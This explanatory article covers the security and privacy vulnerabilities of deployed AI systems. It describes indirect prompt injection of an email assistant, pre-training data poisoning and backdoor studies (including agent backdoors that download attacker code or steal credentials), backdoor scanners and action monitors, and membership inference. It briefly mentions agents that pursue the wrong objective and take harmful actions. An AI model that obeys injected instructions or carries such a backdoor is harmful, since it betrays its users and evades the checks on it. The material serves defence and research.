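# Security and privacy vulnerabilities of widely deployed AI systems

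## Deployed AI systems and the people who can attack them

Security and privacy vulnerabilities of AI systems are weaknesses that let someone make a system act against its owners or users, stop it from working, or extract information from it without permission. Many are common to all software, such as a stolen password or a database that anyone on the internet can open. Others exist because AI systems learn from data and take instructions in ordinary language. Researchers study these in the field of adversarial machine learning.

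Four attacks from that field matter most for the systems now in wide use. Data poisoning adds chosen examples to a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given record was in its training data. Model extraction recovers a model's parameters, or copies its abilities, by querying it. In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an AI system reads so that the system acts against its user or operator. These attacks need different kinds of access, so a person who can carry out one often cannot carry out another. Going through one system part by part is the easiest way to see who can carry out which attack.

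### An email and document assistant

An accounting firm might give its staff an AI assistant that can search their mailboxes and the firm's document store, open web pages, and write and send replies. The firm pays to use a model it did not build. The provider, an AI company, hosts the model on its own servers, and a small program at the firm passes text to and from it. A deployment is the model in use, together with the firm's data, tools and permissions.

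The model itself is a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual training sequence. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in text collected largely from the internet. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of example answers written by people. Finally, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer uses their preferences to guide a last round of adjustment.

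Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data to make the best use of the computing power devoted to it. The provider's staff can't read that much text, so they don't know everything the model learned from.

Weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so the assistant does not learn from this morning's email. Anything it needs to know about the email must be in the text of the request, called the prompt. The prompt includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and might tell the assistant to be brief and to keep client data inside the firm. The context window is the space for everything the model can take into account at once: the system prompt, the employee's question, the earlier conversation and any documents.

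The firm's program reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from other programs. The provider's other customers can use the same API. Some APIs return only text, while others also return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens or let customers fine-tune their own version of the model. Each of these features increases what a customer can learn or change.

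Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find out what a client, Mr Harlow, wants changed in his tax return, and to reply to him. The firm's program combines the system prompt with the request and sends both to the model through the API. The model outputs a command, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for Harlow's name. The program runs the search, adds the emails it finds to the context and calls the model again. The model then outputs a command to fetch last year's return from the document store. On the third call, it outputs a reply to Harlow and a command to send it.

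Retrieval means finding relevant documents and adding them to the context. Tools are the functions for searching, fetching and sending. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, usually in a loop like this one, where each result becomes part of the next prompt.

By the end of the loop, Harlow's emails are in the same run of text as the firm's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of such applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command.

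### Who can write to it and who can read from it

The provider gathered much of its training text from public web pages, so people who publish web pages can influence the model slightly. They cannot be sure that the provider will collect their page, and they see the effect only once the new model is released. Attackers use this access for data poisoning. People the provider pays to write sample answers or compare outputs have similar access at a later stage of training. If the firm has the provider fine-tune a version of the model on its old client letters, anyone who can add a letter to that collection also has this kind of access.

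Paying customers, by contrast, cannot open the weights or the training data, but the outputs they receive depend on both. A customer can use membership inference to test whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the answer alone can do harm when the data come from a medical study of patients with a rare disease. A customer may also try training-data extraction, which means getting the model to output text it memorised, or try to copy the model by collecting enough of its answers. Providers normally reserve a fine-tuned version for the account that paid for it, so a stranger with an API account can probe the general model but needs a login at a firm to probe a version fine-tuned on that firm's client letters.

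An attacker who emails the firm needs neither an account nor money. If a search brings the email into the assistant's context, any instructions in it are included, which makes prompt injection possible. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an email assistant could then forward certain messages to an inbox that the attacker controls, or send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the user's contact list. The victim is usually the employee who asked the assistant an innocent question.

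People who publish web pages can also use this route, because the assistant opens pages while it works. An instruction on a page it opens takes effect immediately, but only in that deployment, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In data poisoning, by contrast, a poisoned page in the training data alters the weights and so can affect every deployment of the model.

Vassilev and colleagues call the third party's attack *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get past a model's own restrictions, for instance to obtain an answer that the provider trained the model to refuse.

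The last group of attackers is outsiders who can reach the servers. The provider and the firm both run ordinary computers with login pages, stored conversations and the code that connects the tools. Someone who finds an open database of past conversations can read them without sending the model anything. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies, but this section includes them because the firm's loss is the same as in an attack through the model.

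| Point of access | Who has it in the example | Attacks | Term in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | People who publish web pages; people paid to write or rate answers | Data poisoning | Training data control |
| API | Paying customers; the firm's own staff | Membership inference, training-data extraction, model extraction, jailbreaks | Query access |
| Content read during use | People who send email, share documents or publish web pages | Prompt injection | Resource control |
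| Weights | The provider's staff | Altering the model directly | Model control |
| Servers and stored data | Anyone who can reach them over a network | Ordinary break-ins and leaks | Left to cybersecurity taxonomies |

The row for the weights is short because the firm rents its model. If the firm had downloaded a model with openly released weights, the row would also include whoever published the file. That publisher could have trained a backdoor into the model, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

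One person can also hold several kinds of access. An attacker might plant a backdoor through web pages in the training data and, much later, send the firm an email that contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues found that backdoor attacks are the only attacks on predictive systems, such as image classifiers and spam filters, that require control of both the training data and the later input.

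Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and works through the normal interface. Customers and email senders start with black-box access, but a successful model extraction gives them some of the missing knowledge. Attack texts developed on an openly released model also sometimes work against closed models.

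Security engineers classify the damage from an attack by the property it breaks. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can get at information. Integrity means that a system and its data stay as their owner intends. Availability means that authorized users can use a system promptly and reliably. A single malicious email could break any of these in the accounting firm, by making the assistant forward Harlow's tax return, misreport what he asked for, or run through a long useless task before it answers anyone. Vassilev and colleagues say "privacy" where most security engineers say confidentiality, and they include theft of the model's own details. For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, they add the goal of misuse, where the attacker wants the system to do something its owner has tried to prevent, as in a jailbreak.

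### Vulnerability and exposure

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself, so an office rule that lets the assistant send email without anyone checking it may count as one. A threat is a person or group with the ability and the will to exploit a weakness, such as a criminal gang that wants tax records. The attack surface, according to NIST's glossary, is the set of points where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" a system. The rows of the table are a rough list of these points for the assistant.

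Exposure is harder to define, and writers use the word loosely. In its most useful sense, it is the loss a deployment can expect from attacks over some period, which depends on who can reach the weakness, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. IEEE's overview *Vulnerability* explains that a weakness causes harm only if someone is capable of exploiting it and has a path to reach it.

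A system can therefore be vulnerable but hardly exposed. Suppose the firm first tries out a version of the assistant that can search only a folder of internal manuals written by two of the partners, and can only show its answers on the screen. The model is the same as before and would follow an instruction hidden in a manual as readily as one hidden in an email. But only the two partners can put text into the folder, and a planted instruction could do little more than mislead a colleague.

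Then the firm connects the mailboxes and the send function. The model is the same, but anyone who knows the firm's email address can now get text into its context, and a successful attack can send client records to a stranger. Even the cautious version can accidentally start to take in untrusted content if an employee saves a client's PDF in the folder of manuals. Untrusted content is anything a system reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written.

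An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack works. In a laboratory test of prompt injection, the tester has usually already given the model the attack text, so the rate measures vulnerability. It doesn't measure how many people try this attack against accounting firms, or how often their text would reach the model. Those numbers are also needed to estimate aggregate exposure, the expected loss summed over all deployments in a period.

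The firm has much more control over its exposure than over the vulnerability, which lies in a model that the firm cannot repair and the provider cannot easily repair. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, which often relies on methods with mathematical proofs of security under stated conditions. Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work, until someone finds a way round them. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that prompt injection is possible wherever a model is exposed to untrusted sources, and to limit the damage in advance, for example by dividing the work among several models with different permissions.

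### The NIST taxonomy

The classification by access comes from adversarial machine learning, a field older than chatbots. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted computer security tools, starting in 2006 with software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, followed by spam filters in 2008. Much of the later work concerned image classifiers, and researchers found that small changes to a picture could make a system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Researchers published more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024, and different communities used different words for the same things.

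NIST began trying to settle the vocabulary with a draft, NIST (2019), and published voluntary guidelines in January 2024. The current final edition, NIST AI 100-2, dates from March 2025. A draft successor came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, for which it has a separate index. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the new term in official communications; it doesn't reflect a change in the technology.

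An agent can cause a security failure without being attacked if its model pursues the wrong objective and takes harmful actions. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a call for comments from January 2026, lists this risk alongside manipulated input and poisoned models. The risk falls under alignment research rather than adversarial machine learning.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) instead sorts attacks by the direction of influence between data and models. Poisoning and jailbreaks both run from data to model, membership inference runs from model to data, and model extraction runs from one model to another. This scheme is less helpful to the accounting firm than classifying attackers by their access, because it puts the publisher of a web page and a misbehaving user in the same class. However, it makes it easier to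 see how attacks affect one another. The paper cites work in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and other work in which a backdoor made a later model extraction less effective.

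## Data poisoning of training sets

Data poisoning happens during training, so the attacker finishes before the developer releases the model. Some attackers want to change a model's general behaviour, for instance by making it favour one car brand over another. Others want a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as an odd string of characters, a date or a topic. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one.

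### Errors, poisoning and planted content

Bad training data counts as data poisoning only if someone chose it for its effect on a model. If a clerk at an accounting firm types the wrong filing deadline into forty client letters, and the firm's provider later fine-tunes a model on them, the model may learn the wrong deadline, but this is an honest error. If a resentful employee adds forty such letters to mislead the model, that is data poisoning. The files could be identical in both cases, so inspecting the data will not always reveal which one happened.

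An attack is data poisoning only if it is deliberate and affects training. Instructions hidden in an email to a finished assistant are prompt injection, because training is already over. Security writers also use "poisoning" for attacks on an agent's saved memory, document store or add-ons, but those don't involve training either.

Poisoning is harder to classify when a publisher floods the web with slanted articles in the hope that AI models will learn the slant. This is data poisoning without a backdoor, since the slant needs no trigger. It is poisoning even if every sentence is true, because the definition depends on why the publisher chose the examples, not on whether they are accurate. A newspaper that prints the same slant for its human readers isn't poisoning data, although a model may learn the slant just as well.

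If a chatbot finds one of the articles through a web search and repeats it, training may not be the cause. An investigator can check by switching off the search tool and asking again, or by asking a model whose training data is older than the articles.

### How a few examples survive in a huge training set

In pre-training, the developer's software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text. One such adjustment is a gradient step.

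An attacker's documents might each contain normal prose, then a made-up tag, then random tokens. The model predicts the random tokens badly, which produces a large adjustment to its weights. Training could reduce the error by making random tokens more likely everywhere, but that would worsen predictions on ordinary text, so later clean batches would reverse it. Training could also make random tokens more likely only after the tag. Ordinary text doesn't contain the tag, so clean batches do little to undo this change, and each further poisoned document strengthens it.

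If this account is right, adding clean text should barely weaken a backdoor, and the number of poisoned documents should matter more than their share of the data. General damage to a model should depend on the share, because in that case poisoned and clean texts affect the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage by corrupting part of the training data without any trigger. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed the power law Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the data. The exponent a varied with model size and training time.

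### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption poisoning becomes less practical as models grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported what were then the largest pre-training experiments on poisoning. The work was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

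The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

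Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to create a denial-of-service backdoor, which would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

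The charts in Anthropic's account of the study support the description "near-constant," though the larger models were slightly easier to poison in this experiment. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the three larger ones. The backdoor began working in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and in the smallest model after about 150 to 250.

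The poisoned share of the data fell steeply as the models grew. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Dividing that number by the size of each standard training set gives the share:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
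| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share in the last row is about a twenty-second of the share in the first, yet the attack worked in both. (The 6-billion-token set, which the team used for some of the smallest models, had a share of 0.007%.)

Souly and colleagues then checked whether something other than the number of poisoned examples could explain the result. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, using Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from every stage of training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack success rate was the share of triggered prompts on which it switched. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates.

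Starting from an earlier or later point in training made little difference either, but packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each example less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps to learn the behaviour, which fits the account above.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted the formula S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β) to the results, where S is the success rate on triggered requests, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm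 of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds ln(5/3) ÷ −ln(0.86), or between three and four poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact figure is less meaningful than the fact that it is small.

They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the language-switching backdoor. The success rate on triggered prompts passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, had a far larger effect than the amount of clean data. In a separate test with 1,000 examples, changing it moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

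### Later training and more harmful goals

The researchers deliberately chose an easy target in the gibberish backdoor. They could measure it without fine-tuning, and it would do far less harm than data theft. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and none of the 72 models went through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

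Souly and colleagues found some evidence that later training would help the defender. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They then fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts fell almost to zero. About 100 such examples brought the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. But these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may not have examples that do this.

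A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with a much more harmful goal through a complete training process. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean examples, preference training and practice on real tasks to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Since the attacker can change that program at any time, the same backdoor could serve many purposes.

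One version of the trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic". Such paths could appear naturally on the targeted company's computers, so the attacker would not have to send anything to the finished agent. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, it did so at least once on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, worked much less well. With that trigger, the largest agent produced the command in 1.8% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts.

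The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule in prose, for example in a note about a software update. With the file-path trigger, the prose version reached the 92.7% figure and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule from prose as a fact, which nothing in later training contradicts, whereas training on clean conversations easily overwrites a conversational pattern.

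These results extend the 2025 study by showing that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean training and get stronger with model size, at least up to 4 billion parameters. They also limit its findings, because 0.1% of that training set was about 500,000 documents, and when Hu and colleagues used only 250, the attack success rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts.

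The two studies are not quite comparable because the later study used much shorter documents. Its 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. But even 2,500 of the shorter documents, containing about 500,000 tokens, had almost no effect. The runs with few documents also used only one random seed each, and their results were erratic. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the larger one. These data are not yet enough to infer a constant number of documents for this kind of backdoor.

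Fine-tuning studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour and the training method. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to steal the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 produced a working backdoor, and success became common only at about 1,000. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a different backdoor that became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. The 2025 study's figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour, but the finding that extra clean data offers little protection is more general.

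Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data can help an attacker hide a backdoor. When the clean examples were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, the backdoor misfired on at most 2% of ordinary prompts in 31 of the 36 models where it worked. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, it stayed within that limit in only 7 of 27.

### Routes into web-scale data

An attacker still has to get the poisoned documents into a training set. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer.

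In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to poison training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) takes them as its starting point. The first exploits public datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pages separately. If a listed domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and put new content at the old address. The second exploits Wikipedia. Developers generally train on periodic snapshots of it, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot can enter the data even if volunteers remove it soon afterwards. Souly and colleagues cite the 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set. That is more than a thousand times the share of poisoned data that worked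 on the 13-billion-parameter model.

Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could also use comment sections on ordinary websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in open training sets. They simulated the attack by replacing comments in saved copies of the pages, because posting on live sites could have harmed real users. A planted comment has to pass three stages:

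- The page must have comments. This was true of 3.4% of pages.
- The software that extracts text from the page must keep the comment. It kept 71.9%.
- The page must pass the filters that remove spam, foreign languages and low-quality writing. About 5.5% did.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments. That number is a lower limit, since many sites require a login or block automated posting. Online advertisements were useless for this purpose because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

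However, the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments are not equivalent to 250 of those documents. Some developers also now use another model to rewrite web text before training, which would make the gibberish attack fail. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of slanted claims.

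Graf and colleagues also measured the effect of slanted claims, which the publisher in the earlier example wants models to learn. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They counted how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For the largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised this rate from 52.5% to 71.5%, and poisoning even 0.001% raised it to 63.7%.

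After clean fine-tuning, most of the effect disappeared. The largest model preferred the favoured company 54.0% of the time, against 51.3% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning. When the slanted texts looked like ordinary writing rather than a labelled dialogue, no effect remained at that size. Larger models also kept less of the slant than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. One plausible reason is that the training data contains plenty of other text about the two car makers to offset the slant, but nothing that conflicts with a rule about an unusual trigger. On this evidence, a publisher can shift a raw model's preferences fairly easily, but less easily those of a finished assistant.

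### Filtering, provenance and backdoor detection

Developers can try to remove poisoned documents before training. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested discard most web pages, but they are designed to remove poor writing, not attacks. They kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. The team recommends dropping comments, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text outsiders have recently added. These methods rely on provenance, the record of where a text came from and who could have changed it. The team did not measure how well these methods work.

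When a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model, filtering has to be extremely thorough. A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 poisoned documents in the raw data still leaves 250.

A defender can check a trained model for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three signs. First, a trigger tends to dominate the model's output regardless of the rest of the prompt. Second, backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples when given only the formatting codes that normally surround a conversation. Third, part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. The scanner collects memorised text from the model, searches it for suspicious phrases and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

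Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and calls it effective, with few false alarms. Its announcement gives no detection rate. The scanner needs access to the weights, so customers of closed models can't use it. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

A backdoor triggered by a topic can be harder to find than one triggered by a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether models leak their poisoned examples, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

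*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to search for a trigger never found the real one, and tended to find general jailbreaks instead. A simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

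But Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list of candidates. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure the list includes it, and the list grows quickly when the trigger is a phrase, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million pairs. The researchers concluded that no method reliably found every backdoor. They also found that models with backdoors often became easier to jailbreak in general, which an auditor could at least take as a sign that something is wrong.

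Detecting triggered prompts is much easier once someone knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers chose the triggers themselves, and internal features of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

Defenders can also protect agents by checking each action before it takes effect, without looking for the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small, fast model screens every command and passes the most suspicious ones to a larger model that reads the conversation. In a test on 10,007 commands, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same, so the test does not show how the monitor would handle a variety of attacks. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions, limit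 what an agent may do, and require human approval for risky commands than to try to guarantee clean data.

### Why the risk follows the number of models

An attacker poisons a training set once, rather than once per user, so the chance that a model contains a backdoor stays the same when its user base grows from one million to one hundred million. That chance changes only when a developer trains a model on data the attacker could reach.

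Developers train on much of the same data. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the successor to Dolma, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open training sets. When another company trains a model on the same archive, the attacker gets another chance to plant the backdoor at no extra cost. If each of m models has a probability q of picking up the backdoor, the expected number of affected models is m × q, regardless of the number of users. Models that learn from another model's outputs may add to the total.

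A working backdoor can do more damage when a model has more users, but how much more depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker must get it into the input of each assistant or agent, so the harm grows with the number of deployments the attacker can reach. The attacker doesn't have to deliver a trigger such as a date or an ordinary file path, and a backdoor triggered by a date could activate in every deployment of the model on the same day.

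## Membership inference and the recovery of training data

Some attacks recover information about training data from a trained model's outputs, whereas data poisoning alters a model through its training data.

### What each attack reveals

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Training-data extraction can reveal details the attacker never had, because the model outputs memorised text. In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a person, such as age and medication, and uses the model to guess another, such as a diagnosis.

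A correct guess about a person's attribute doesn't show that their record was in the training data. If a model has learned that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for diabetes, it can help someone infer that a neighbour who takes the drug has diabetes. Removing the neighbour's record from the training data wouldn't prevent this inference, though it would prevent anyone from extracting that record.

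Membership alone can be sensitive when everyone in the training data has something in common. Suppose an addiction clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' intake forms, which contain only names, addresses, employers and dates of birth. An employer could fill in the same form for an employee from staff files and test whether the model was trained on it. The employer already knows everything on the form, but a positive result would mean that the employee was a patient. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) used hospital discharge records in an early demonstration for the same reason. If a model is trained on the open web, a positive result for a public blog post reveals only that a crawler collected it.

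When a model with no search tool recites a poem from its title, the words come from its weights. This is training-data extraction even if the poem appears on thousands of web pages and nobody loses any privacy. The recitation also shows that the poem was in the training data, but not that any particular page was, because the model could have learned the words from any of the copies.

Repeating a poem that the user pasted into the prompt is not extraction of training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen, and asked it to repeat them. It copied both kinds equally often, so repeating a passage this way is not evidence that the model memorized it.

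### How membership inference works

A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so better predictions have lower loss. Training lowers the loss on the training texts. The simplest attack is therefore to classify a record as part of the training data if the model's average loss on its tokens is below some cut-off.

Judging membership by loss alone confuses memorised texts with texts that are easy to predict. For example, a standard cover letter might have a loss of 2.0 and an odd, misspelled complaint a loss of 3.0, which makes the cover letter look more like a member of the training set. But if models trained without either text would have a loss of 2.1 on the cover letter and 3.8 on the complaint, the complaint is the likelier member, because its loss is 0.8 lower than expected and the cover letter's is only 0.1 lower. The attacker therefore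 has to compare the model's loss on a record with the loss expected had the record been left out of training.

Shokri and colleagues estimated this difference by training models of their own to imitate the target. They knew which records each imitation had seen, so they could train a classifier to recognise how predictions on familiar records differ from predictions on new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, which makes the comparison separately for each record. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them include the record. Their losses on the record form two distributions, one for models that saw it ("in") and one for models that didn't ("out"). The attacker then looks up the target model's loss in both:

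Λ = p(loss | in) ÷ p(loss | out)

A Λ of 1 means the loss tells the attacker nothing, and a high Λ points to membership.

The attacker must still choose a cut-off score above which a record counts as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises both. Researchers often summarise performance across all cut-offs by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues preferred to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, because an attack can have a fairly high AUC without identifying any member with confidence.

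Even an attack with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 10% are in the training data, using an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The attack flags 5 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members, so only 5 of the 14 flagged people, or about 36%, are members. That is more than three times the 10% rate among all the people tested, but the attack misses the other 95 members.

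### Attacks on large pretrained models

For years, most membership inference attacks on large pretrained models did little better than guessing in fair tests. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, often in a single pass, so each document changes the weights very little. Near-copies of web pages also make members harder to distinguish from non-members. Training even one reference model of that size is so expensive that researchers mostly used weaker attacks that don't need one.

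Some papers nevertheless reported AUCs of about 0.8. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces these results to a flaw in the test sets. Those papers used texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. Texts from different periods differ in topic and vocabulary, so an attack can sort them by date without detecting whether the model was trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with non-members that mention events of 2023, such as the flight of a Chinese balloon over North America.

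*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries to try to reduce the problem. Other recent tests have introduced new flaws. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports high scores, but some of its non-members are questions paired with wrong answers. A model will usually respond differently to right and wrong answers, whether or not it trained on either.

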